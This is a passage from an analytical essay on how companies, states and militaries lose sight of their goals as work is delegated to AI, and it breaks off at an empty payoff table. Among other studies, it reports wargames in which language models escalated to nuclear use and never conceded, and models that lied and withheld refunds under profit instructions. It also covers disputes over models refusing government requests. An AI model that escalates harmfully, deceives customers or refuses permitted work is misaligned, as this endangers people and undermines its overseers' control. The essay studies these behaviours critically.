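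For a company, value capture would turn an instructed objective into a final goal. Suppose the freight board adopts punctuality as a sign of good service, and ten years later its directors care about punctuality for its own sake. They endorse their objective, so on Frankfurt's view they may be responsible for it, but they no longer have a reason to ask what it leaves out. The second remedy, that people keep correcting the objective, then fails because nobody wants to correct it.

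Delegating work to AI could make companies more likely to lose sight of goals they don't measure. A manager who visits a delivery company's depot may notice that the drivers look exhausted or that customers have stopped chatting with them. Directors who know the company mainly through an AI system's reports will learn what the system records. They could ask it to look for other things, but only if they still remember that those things matter.

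### Goals in ordinary language

The most capable AI systems no longer need a goal to be turned into a formula, though much of this reasoning assumes they do. The freight board could tell its system to serve customers well, keep the trucks safe and treat the town decently. The system already contains a good deal of information about what people want from a freight company, so it wouldn't treat the brakes as worthless just because the board forgot to mention them.

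OpenAI asks for this kind of understanding in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company wrote that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the five values include faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, and care for the people a model's work affects.

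*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage criticizing models that follow instructions only literally or optimize for "immediate approval", as well as models that make the opposite error of privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should instead point out consequences the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. This would help people revise their goals as they learn more, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend.

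A model that behaved this way would also avoid part of the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Like the builder who works carefully for a fixed price, it wouldn't need a bonus to do either task. The board could ask for good service without paying for punctuality alone.

Models don't yet behave this way reliably. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. El and Zou instructed their models in ordinary language to stay truthful, but training them on what the audience preferred still made most of the problems more common. Those models were small, but much more capable ones also lied and withheld refunds when Andon Labs told them to maximize profit.

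A developer also needs a way to tell whether a model follows such a document. OpenAI gives an automated grader the model's response, the Spec, and a rubric that researchers have checked against human judgments. A rubric can cover far more than a count of on-time deliveries, but if developers trained models to score well on it, anything the rubric missed would again be an omitted attribute.

Firms can also tell a model to ignore some of the side effects it identifies. According to Mowshowitz, controlling side effects used to be among the Spec's highest-level rules and is now a principle that users can explicitly override, though he adds that this may change little in practice. Still, a company under pressure to cut costs could use that override.

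### What competition still rewards

Suppose the freight board gives its AI system a broad goal in ordinary language, and the system interprets it correctly. The system splits 100 units of effort evenly between punctuality and everything else. A rival puts all 100 into punctuality. In the square-root example, the board's company provides a service worth 41% more but scores 7.1 on punctuality, compared with the rival's 10. If customers choose carriers from a website that lists only punctuality, the rival gets the business.

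A company's board might give several AI systems the same broad goal and keep whichever produces the best quarterly figures. This can favour a system that neglects what the figures leave out, even if none of the systems was told about them. Rejection fine-tuning works similarly, keeping the messages that win and discarding the rest, whatever the instructions were.

Competition also rewards things that nobody measures, though. Customers notice rudeness without measuring it, and some leave. Profit over ten years therefore reflects many things that nobody counted separately, and a system that understands them could earn more than one that optimizes a single number. This helps the board with neglected customers, but not with the town. If the town's decline never drives customers away, it won't affect profit over any period.

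AI could also make more things measurable. A model that listened to every customer call could score drivers for courtesy, and the company could then reward both tasks. This would correct some of the imbalance, provided the score was hard to game. Scoring what the depot means to the town would be much harder, partly because residents may disagree about it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, with strong rewards only in the first. The freight company could let an AI system optimize its routes and pay a person a fixed salary to look after customers and the town. This would protect the unmeasured work from the incentives on the measured work. But the accounts would show the salary every month and leave out most of what it paid for, so the company would need enough slack to keep paying it.

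## What states pursue besides security

Governments face a harsher version of the freight board's problem, because a state that falls too far behind its rivals risks conquest. Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), based much of his account of states on the economics of the firm. No higher authority protects states, so each has to protect itself. States that do this badly may lose territory, allies or independence, and the rest copy what worked for the most successful. Waltz also thought that dealing with other states made newcomers more conventional. The Bolsheviks began by preaching world revolution and flouting diplomatic custom, but by 1922 they were attending conferences and signing treaties as other governments did.

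Waltz assumes only that states want to survive, which leaves most of their final goals open. Their aims may range from conquering the world to being left alone, and he allows that a few might rather merge with another state than survive. Security has priority because a state that isn't safe can't count on getting anything else. Once a state has enough security, it can use its remaining resources as it likes, much as a firm can use its slack.

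How much a state has left for other goals depends on what safety costs. Suppose a state with an economy of 50 faces a rival with an economy of 100 that spends 4 on its army. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, the smaller state is safe once it spends about 1.3, or 2.7% of its economy. If an attacker needs only equal forces, the smaller state has to spend 4, or 8%. If the rival then triples its army, the smaller state has to spend 8% in the first case and 24% in the second. A weapon that favours attackers can therefore take away much of a government's discretion even if its rival spends no more than before.

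Glenn Palmer and Clifton Morgan's *A Theory of Foreign Policy* (2006) models every state as wanting two goods at once. Maintenance means protecting the parts of the status quo the state likes, and change means altering the parts it dislikes. Each policy, such as an alliance, an aid programme or a war, produces some mixture of the two, and a limited budget forces the state to trade one against the other. Palmer and Morgan doubt that states deal with security first and everything else afterwards, and they expect states that become stronger to put a larger share of their effort into change. The model doesn't specify what a state will try to change, which could be a border or another country's treatment of prisoners.

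Rivalry can also make it look as if technology dictates how people live. The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2015) proposes a mechanism he calls *military-economic adaptationism*, in which military and economic competition limits which combinations of technology and social organization can last. He adds that how much technology seems to dictate depends heavily on the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one ministry for ten years will find officials arguing over a technology and shaping it, while someone who compares many states over two centuries may find that those which refused a useful technology later adopted it or lost power.

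Japan's Tokugawa rulers kept tight control of firearms for more than two centuries, while no foreign power seriously threatened the islands. Within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853, Japan had introduced conscription, compulsory schooling and a new land tax, largely on foreign models. The Tokugawa rulers had a real choice about firearms, but only as long as Japan's rivals stayed away.

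### How often conquest removes a state

Selection among states can be strict only if states that neglect their defence often disappear. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, counts a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, one state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had about a third as many states as today, so each faced a risk of roughly 0.5% a year, or more than 20% over fifty years. At that rate, the world would now lose about one state a year.

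Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, finds that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945, though North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq tried to annex Kuwait in 1990 but failed. Fazal also counts as state deaths some occupations that left borders unchanged, such as those after the US invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq.

Low mortality doesn't prove that selection is weak, since all states might arm themselves well enough to survive. But Fazal also finds only a tenuous relationship between a state's power and its survival. The states most likely to die were buffers, caught between two rivals that each feared the other would take the territory first. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided Poland between 1772 and 1795, for instance. If a state's survival depends largely on its location, selection gives its government less reason to prefer one goal over another.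 Fazal's finding about power probably understates the value of an army, because states in dangerous places tend to build bigger ones.

Counting state deaths also misses selection that acts directly on goals. When Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact in 1956, the Soviet Union invaded and installed a friendlier government, but claimed no Hungarian land. Hungary survived as a state, but the people who had chosen to leave the pact lost power. Similarly, a company can stay in business after its shareholders dismiss a board that spent too much on a depot.

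Researchers disagree about why conquest became rare. Fazal, in *State Death*, attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest that the United States backed. In a later essay, she adds nuclear weapons, memories of the Second World War, and trade, which lets countries obtain each other's resources without fighting. Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, argues that most of the evidence for the norm's influence does not hold up against newer data. Attempts to take whole countries declined, but attempts to seize small areas remained common. Challengers increasingly chose places with few inhabitants and no garrison, hoping to avoid a war. On this account, a state that neglects its defences is more likely to lose a small piece of territory than to be conquered entirely.

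PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, reports that Douglas Lemke's study of state survival since 1810 includes groups that hold territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland. Surprisingly, the norm after 1945 appears to have improved survival more for those groups than for sovereign states.

If the norm does protect weak states, their freedom to choose their goals depends on other countries continuing to respect it. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 to try to take the entire country, and RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) describes the norm as crumbling. *Might Unmakes Right* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2025) describes Donald Trump's talk of using force to gain territory as a further threat to it.

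### Armies and welfare budgets

Most governments spend far more on welfare than on defence. According to SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm, the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, or 2.5% of its output. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, spend about 21% of theirs on public social programmes such as pensions, health care and benefits. The table combines SIPRI's estimates for 2024 with rounded OECD figures from about the same time:

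| Country | Military spending, % of GDP | Public social spending, % of GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 3.4 | About 20 |
| South Korea | 2.6 | About 15 |
| France | 2.1 | About 31 |
| Germany | 1.9 | About 28 |

South Korea spends half as much of its GDP on social programmes as France does. It spends half a percentage point more on defence, but that explains very little of the gap. The two countries also have different pension systems and political histories. War can quickly take away a state's freedom to choose what it spends on, though. Ukraine spent about 34% of its GDP on its armed forces in 2024, and could sustain its other public services only with foreign aid.

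In June 2025 NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP on security by 2035, with 3.5% for core defence and up to 1.5% for related purposes such as infrastructure and cybersecurity. A country that raised core defence from 2% to 3.5% of GDP and took all the money from a social budget of 21% of GDP would cut that budget by about 7%. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said that the target was incompatible with his country's welfare state and that Spain could meet its military commitments by spending 2.1%. In response, US President Donald Trump threatened higher tariffs on Spain, an American ally that is a long way from Russia.

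Johannes Marzian and Christoph Trebesch of the Kiel Institute (2025) studied about 150 years of government budgets and found that states mostly financed military build-ups with debt and higher taxes, with no general pattern of cuts to social spending. Europe may find it harder to protect social spending now, because many of the earlier build-ups began when taxes were much lower and populations younger.

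The Baltic states show how much governments can differ under a similar threat. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are small, border Russia and joined NATO on the same day in 2004. In 2014, Estonia still had conscription and was spending about 1.9% of GDP on defence, while Latvia and Lithuania had ended conscription and were spending about 0.9%. Lithuania brought conscription back in 2015, after Russia annexed Crimea, and Latvia did so after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. By 2024 all three were spending around 3% or more. The three governments made different choices while an attack seemed unlikely, and much more similar ones once the danger was plain.

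Costa Rica went further and abolished its army after a civil war in 1948. When rebels backed by Nicaragua invaded in 1955, the Organization of American States intervened and the United States sold Costa Rica four fighter planes for a dollar each. Costa Rica has survived for more than 75 years without an army, partly because another country had one and was willing to help. Not every state could make the same choice, because at least one would need an army to help the others.

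### What bond markets punish

States that borrow also have to satisfy lenders. In the 1990s, many people feared that investors would refuse to lend to governments with generous welfare states, or charge them so much interest that they had to cut back. The political scientist Layna Mosley tested this by interviewing and surveying professional investors and comparing the interest rates that governments paid. In *Room to Move* (2000), she found that when lending to rich countries' governments, investors react strongly to a few broad indicators, mainly inflation and the government's deficit, but give little weight to how a government raises or spends its money.

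Suppose one government collects 27% of GDP in taxes and spends 30%, while another collects 47% and spends 50%. Both have a deficit of 3% of GDP, so if their inflation rates are also equal, Mosley's investors would treat them much the same, although the second can afford a far larger welfare state. Tax cuts caused Britain's trouble with lenders in September 2022. Liz Truss's government announced about £45 billion of cuts without explaining how it would pay for them, borrowing costs jumped, and she resigned within weeks.

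Poorer countries have less room to choose their goals. Mosley finds that investors worry more about default there, so they examine a wider range of policies, including what the government spends its money on. They mostly don't do this in rich countries, because default is unlikely and studying a budget in detail takes time. AI could do that study in very little time. Investors might then react to policies they used to ignore, but only if the details helped to predict inflation or default. A lender who learns how much Denmark spends on childcare has no reason to charge it a higher interest rate if Denmark is just as likely to repay.

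Borrowing to rearm could reduce this room. A government that added 1.5% of GDP a year to its deficit would worsen one of the few numbers investors watch, and might then have to raise taxes or cut other spending.

### Schools and pensions as means to power

This social spending might be a poor measure of what states want for its own sake. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the sociologist Charles Tilly argues that European rulers built their states largely to fight wars. Wars required soldiers, money and supplies, and the people who had them could resist handing them over. Rulers therefore bargained with them, and over time conceded rights, courts, parliaments and eventually public services. On this view, governments often built schools and hospitals in exchange for the resources to wage war.

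Some statistical evidence supports this. Philippe Aghion and three colleagues (2019) found that countries tended to invest heavily in state primary schooling when they faced military rivals or threats from their neighbours. Transitions to democracy were associated with less investment.

Agustina Paglayan finds a different motive in *Raised to Obey* (2024). Governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schooling after internal conflict, because rulers feared their own people and wanted to teach children to obey. In many countries, most children had access to primary school well before democracy arrived. Both explanations can be true, since a ruler might want literate soldiers as well as peasants who don't rebel.

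Either motive makes spending weaker evidence of goals. A king who loved his subjects and a king who wanted conscripts might both have built schools, just as directors with different aims might both offer a sales bonus. But the schools might have taught different things. Paglayan stresses that many early school systems put moral discipline ahead of useful skills, which a king who wanted his subjects to prosper would probably not have done. So the ruler's goal could still make a difference that enrollment figures would not show.

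Military need explains modern welfare less well. Many European countries ended conscription and shrank their armies after the Cold War, yet average public social spending in the OECD rose from about 17% of GDP in 1990 to about 21%. Pensions are the largest item, and they go mostly to people who will never fight and no longer work. Pensions can also be seen as a means, since Otto von Bismarck introduced them in Germany in 1889 partly to win workers away from socialism, and people may work more willingly if they expect support in old age. But pensioners also vote, so governments that want to stay in office consider their interests.

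If a state no longer needed its citizens' labour, their votes would keep their formal value, but rulers could have less reason to keep holding elections and to accept the results. A government that ignores the people who pay most of its taxes and fill its army risks strikes, tax evasion and mutiny, and it would risk much less if AI systems did the work and the fighting.

### States that live on oil

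Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to ensure its citizens' representation. Oil states are the nearest existing test, because they get much of their money without taxing their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and the government can also use it to buy supporters and pay for police.

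Later studies dispute how general this is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no sign that growing reliance on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments nationalized their oil industries and began to collect much more of the profit. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect of AI revenue would depend on who collects it. A government that took most of the profits would resemble an oil state after nationalization, while a government that let AI companies keep the profits would depend on those companies.

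Safety from conquest can further weaken a ruler's dependence on citizens. Fazal cites work by the political scientist Boaz Atzili on how fixed borders freed the leaders of weak states from having to defend their territory. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, didn't need a strong army to hold off his neighbours, so he could concentrate on extracting the country's wealth for himself. Weaker selection gave him more choice of goals without giving the people of Zaire more influence over them. He resembles the managers who let costs rise once takeover laws protected them, although shareholders can leave more easily than citizens, by selling their shares.

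Norway is the usual counterexample. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and has since built a fund worth about $2 trillion while remaining one of the world's most democratic countries. It had a parliament, universal suffrage and a competent civil service decades before the oil. A fiscal rule limits what the government takes from the fund to about 3% of its value a year on average, and Norwegians still pay high taxes. Norway shows that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but because the Norwegian state still needs its citizens, we can't infer that those institutions would survive if it stopped needing them.

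Kuwait is closer to not needing people's work, though it too needs them for many jobs. Oil pays for most of its government, and its citizens get free health care, subsidies and secure public jobs without paying income tax. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their benefits, so a state can go on providing for people after taking away much of their say in government. But those people then depend on the ruler's goals and have few ways to object if the goals change.

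Comparing AI to oil wealth is too optimistic in one respect, because even an oil state needs some people's cooperation. The shah of Iran had enormous oil revenue and one of the largest armies in the region. In the autumn of 1978 oil workers went on strike and cut production by more than half, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. If machines had run the wells and guarded the palace, the workers and soldiers could not have halted production or left the shah undefended by refusing to serve.

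## Political ends and military objectives in automated war

A government at peace can weigh its army's budget against pensions, but once it is at war, it also has to make sure the fighting serves whatever it is fighting for. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, in *On War* (1832), separated the *purpose* of a war from the *aim* within it. The purpose is what a government wants to gain by fighting, such as a province or a safer border. The aim is what its forces try to achieve to get it, such as destroying an army. The aim works like an instructed objective and is worth pursuing only as far as it serves the purpose.

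Prussia went to war in 1866 to push Austria out of German politics. After it beat Austria's main army at Königgrätz, King Wilhelm I wanted to press on and take Austrian territory. His chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, persuaded him to stop, because Prussia already had what it needed and might want Austria's goodwill later.

Clausewitz held that policy must govern war because fighting has no purpose of its own. Each side has to match the other's effort, which in theory drives both to extremes, and a government can judge how much a victory is worth only by its purpose in fighting. Suzanne Nielsen, a US Army major, reads him as arguing for extensive political influence over military operations, with no clear limit. Helmuth von Moltke, who planned the Königgrätz campaign, thought instead that politicians should decide when to begin and end a war and leave the generals alone in between.

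### The railway timetables of 1914

Moltke's nephew, also called Helmuth von Moltke, was in charge of Germany's war plans in 1914. On 1 August the German ambassador in London reported that Britain might keep France neutral if Germany did not attack it. Kaiser Wilhelm II told Moltke to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise a deployment on that scale. In 1913 the general staff had stopped updating its plan for a mainly eastern campaign. The report from London turned out to be a misunderstanding, and that night the Kaiser let the attack in the west go ahead.

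Other plans were just as awkward. Russia's foreign minister wanted to mobilize only against Austria-Hungary, but the generals warned that this would disrupt any later mobilization against Germany. Germany's plan required troops to seize Liège, in Belgium, within days of mobilizing, so it could not mobilize and then wait. The German chancellor apparently learned about the Liège attack only on 31 July. The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result "war by timetable".

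Historians doubt that the timetables were so binding. Hermann von Staabs, who had run the general staff's railway section, argued after the war that he could have sent the trains east. The Kaiser's order also held up the advance into Luxembourg for several hours, so the army could still obey a political decision. Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that political leaders in Berlin and St Petersburg knew that general mobilization would probably bring war, and chose it anyway. If he is right, they had less of an excuse than some of them later claimed.

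Even if the timetables were binding on 1 August, people had made them so. The army had dropped its eastern plan in peacetime, and no politician had insisted on keeping it. By the time the Kaiser wanted to use it, his staff would have needed months to rebuild it.

### How automation could put the aim first

Automated forces could narrow a government's choices in a similar way, but within minutes. Suppose a system proposes 200 targets a day and a team of officers needs half an hour to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 100 hours, but five teams working ten hours a day have only 50. Their commander can drop half the targets or cut each review to 15 minutes. Ministers would be even further behind, because if they approved a list every morning, the system would be working from a newer one by evening.

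A person can take part in such a decision without controlling it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both people aboard. The British inquiry found that the system had mistaken the plane for an anti-radar missile and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The software's criteria covered missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the threat in Iraq required.

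A system's proposals also depend on what it can recognise and count. A photograph can show a destroyed missile launcher but not an enemy government's growing willingness to negotiate. In Vietnam, US commanders counted enemy dead partly because there was no front line whose movement would show who was winning. A system that learned from such counts would optimize this proxy by finding more people to kill, whether or not their deaths brought a settlement closer.

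A government that cannot review each decision can write rules in advance. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. Such rules preserve political control in the situations the government foresaw. But a government's purpose can change during a war, and Bismarck's decision to stop in 1866 depended on how the fighting had gone.

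A government that fears a faster rival may delegate decisions to AI even if the rival has not. Suppose that losing to a rival with automated decisions would do a government 10 units of harm, while accidents from automating its own decisions would do 2. The government will automate once it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival has. If better technology halves the harm from accidents, the threshold falls to 10%. Two governments could therefore both give up human review, even though each would have kept it if they had trusted each other.

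US policy already contains some of this reasoning. In a strategy signed in January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, who signed the strategy, ordered officials to measure how quickly they deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on the last two. He also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for testing.

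Annett and Giordano, writing for the National Defense University, call the Pentagon's AI drive a "reconfiguration of decision-making authority". But much of Hegseth's AI strategy concerns data, hiring and office work, and its plans for battle management include "decision support" as well as AI agents. It doesn't order anyone to let machines fire without approval. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Hegseth told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his strategy.

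### Cheap prediction and human judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect AI to make people more important in war. They separate prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgment, which Georgia Tech summarizes as working out how best to act in line with goals and values. As prediction becomes easier, good data and clear judgment become more valuable because they make predictions useful. Both are often lacking in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect uncertainty, organizational friction and constant controversy, with people still at the centre.

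Suppose a commander values destroying a launcher at 1 and counts hitting a civilian truck as a loss of 4. She should strike when the chance that a vehicle is a launcher exceeds 4/5, or 80%. A second commander, who counts the same mistake as a loss of 19, should wait for 95%. If the probability their system estimates never exceeds 60%, neither strikes, and the difference in their values has no effect. At 90%, only the first commander strikes.

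At 99% both strike, so very good prediction can make this particular judgment matter less again. But it doesn't settle whether the launcher is worth destroying. If their government is about to sign a ceasefire, a perfectly accurate strike could do more harm than good. Judging whether a target is worth destroying depends on the purpose of the war, and this judgment becomes more valuable as forces become able to hit whatever they choose.

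This is a good reason to want human judgment, but it doesn't guarantee that people will have time to use it. A minister's view of a strike may be valuable but come too late to affect the decision. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) themselves describe human judgment as both an organizational strength and a strategic liability. Their argument also applies better to systems that only make predictions than to systems that recommend actions. A language model's recommendation to strike already reflects some weighting of civilian lives, even if no commander specified it.

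### What it would take to keep control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for judging whether people control a system that acts faster than they can. The *tracking condition* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The *tracing condition* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects.

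Tracking, like the difference test, requires that a system would act differently if people's reasons were different. Suppose a government opens peace talks and wants to spare the road that the enemy's negotiators use. A system that stops attacking the road meets this condition, even if nobody approves its individual strikes. An officer who approves every strike in twenty seconds, without knowing about the talks, does not make the system meet it.

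Tracking leaves open whose reasons should count when people disagree. On 1 August 1914, the German army's deployment responded well to its general staff's reasons but badly to the Kaiser's. A modern force could likewise follow its commanders' reasons closely while ministers want something else. Clausewitz would still count this as a failure of control, because he held that the political purpose must come first.

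It is also hard to check whether a system meets the condition. Testers can change the facts in a simulation and see what the system does, but they cannot try every situation that might arise in a war, and a model that behaves well in one setting may behave very differently in another.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides acted simultaneously, and accidents sometimes made an action more extreme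 than the model had chosen.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |

(The wins leave out games against a copy, and the percentages include them.)

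At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. When one side took a nuclear action, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most between games with and without a deadline. Its median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline, a little above the threshold for nuclear signalling, and 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out war. Payne suggests that training made the model reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so he could not fully separate its effect from that of the scenario's other details.

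All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it once. In his main text, Payne attributes the other two cases to accidents that escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices, but in some footnotes he describes them as GPT-5.2's own decisions. Only the accident explanation supports his view that GPT-5.2 still had a limit it would not cross.

The game's rules explain some of the escalation. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. An all-out strike counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one in the same turn. The game therefore gave the models a military aim and rewarded them for reaching it, but a government would be unlikely to consider it a victory to gain a province if it lost its cities.

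Payne assumed that the models would pursue their state's security, but did not state this purpose in the code. In one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that its aim was to recover territory while avoiding actual nuclear use. In another, Claude accepted a high risk of escalation to keep its state from looking like a declining power. The models had similar information about the crisis but supplied different purposes.

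Earlier studies had similar results. Payne reports that Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis and found that the models were more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

None of these studies can show how often a government with AI advisers would go to war. Real leaders answer to colleagues, allies and voters, and they and their families could die in a nuclear exchange. They can also ignore an adviser or ask for another option. Twenty-one games are too few for precise estimates, and developers have since replaced the models Payne used. The studies give better evidence about the models themselves, which can supply ends that nobody chose. A test without time pressure may not reveal those ends.

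### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon began using the language model Claude in connection with various military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) lists intelligence analysis, modeling and simulation among Claude's uses.

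Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In January Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

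Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while using the Act would treat it as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

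The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though she accepted that the department could choose another supplier. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to do so (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

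Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, or change a model or switch it off once the department had deployed it. Its contract let it forbid two uses, but it had no technical means of stopping them.

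The government's worry still had some basis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. Under that arrangement, an officer seeking an exception during an attack would need a company's approval. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the operational uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A milder case occurred in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, though the agency was using the commercial version and not the one built for national security work.

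Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and neither side proposed that Anthropic should choose the purpose of a war. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough. This objection is about means, so a general who shared all of Hegseth's ends could accept it, and it should weaken as models improve.

Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance went further, because it concerned which ends a government may pursue. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and Reuters reports that the company considers domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Hegseth replied that the president and the American people should decide, not "unelected tech executives". Clausewitz would support him on the conduct of a war, but the public had not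 voted on this use of AI either. Allowing "all lawful uses" leaves Congress and the courts to set the limit, and if the law is out of date, officials decide for themselves until it is updated.

Anthropic survived its refusal, although it says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. It is less clear that the refusal made a difference. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. If any capable supplier will accept the terms, one company's refusal delays the military and adds to its expenses but does not stop it. The Pentagon gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that by April the National Security Agency was using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. A supplier probably has more influence when its model is hard to replace.

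If models replace soldiers who could have refused an order, some of the soldiers' influence passes to whoever trains the models. A contract that permits all lawful uses doesn't remove that influence. Payne's games suggest that if a department changes supplier, the new models may be more or less prone to escalate under the same orders.

Hegseth's strategy requires tests of whether models answer objectively and forbids "ideological" tuning that interferes with truthful answers. But a model that answers truthfully about the odds of a nuclear exchange must still give some weight to avoiding one, and the developer's training will set that weight if political leaders don't.

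## Setting goals through the rules of the market

When the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" of Claude, it left the limits to Congress and the courts. Many economists would also leave the limits on firms to the law. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman wrote that business's only social responsibility is to increase its profits while staying within "the rules of the game". He meant open competition without deception or fraud, but a society can add other rules. If voters want freight companies to keep their small-town depots, they can tax companies that close them. Even a board that cares only about profit would then have a reason to keep the depots open.

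People could choose goals for a whole market even if no single firm in it had a choice. The economist James Buchanan distinguished between choosing the rules of a game and choosing moves within it. A chess player who wants a slower game will lose on time if she thinks for longer, but both players can agree to allow more time before they begin. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people agree on lasting rules more easily than on particular outcomes, because they can't tell in advance whom a rule will favour.

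Karl Homann, a German business ethicist, concluded that the proper place for morality in a market economy is its framework of rules. William Baumol (1991) argued in *Perfect Markets and Easy Virtue* that free entry punishes a firm's generosity just as it punishes waste, so he looked to measures that change every firm's costs at once. Homann still held that where the rules have gaps, firms have a duty to find ways to make good conduct profitable or to press for better rules.

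### A costly safeguard

Suppose two firms each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard, such as a long safety test before every release. The table gives their yearly profits, with A's first:

| | B keeps it | B drops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
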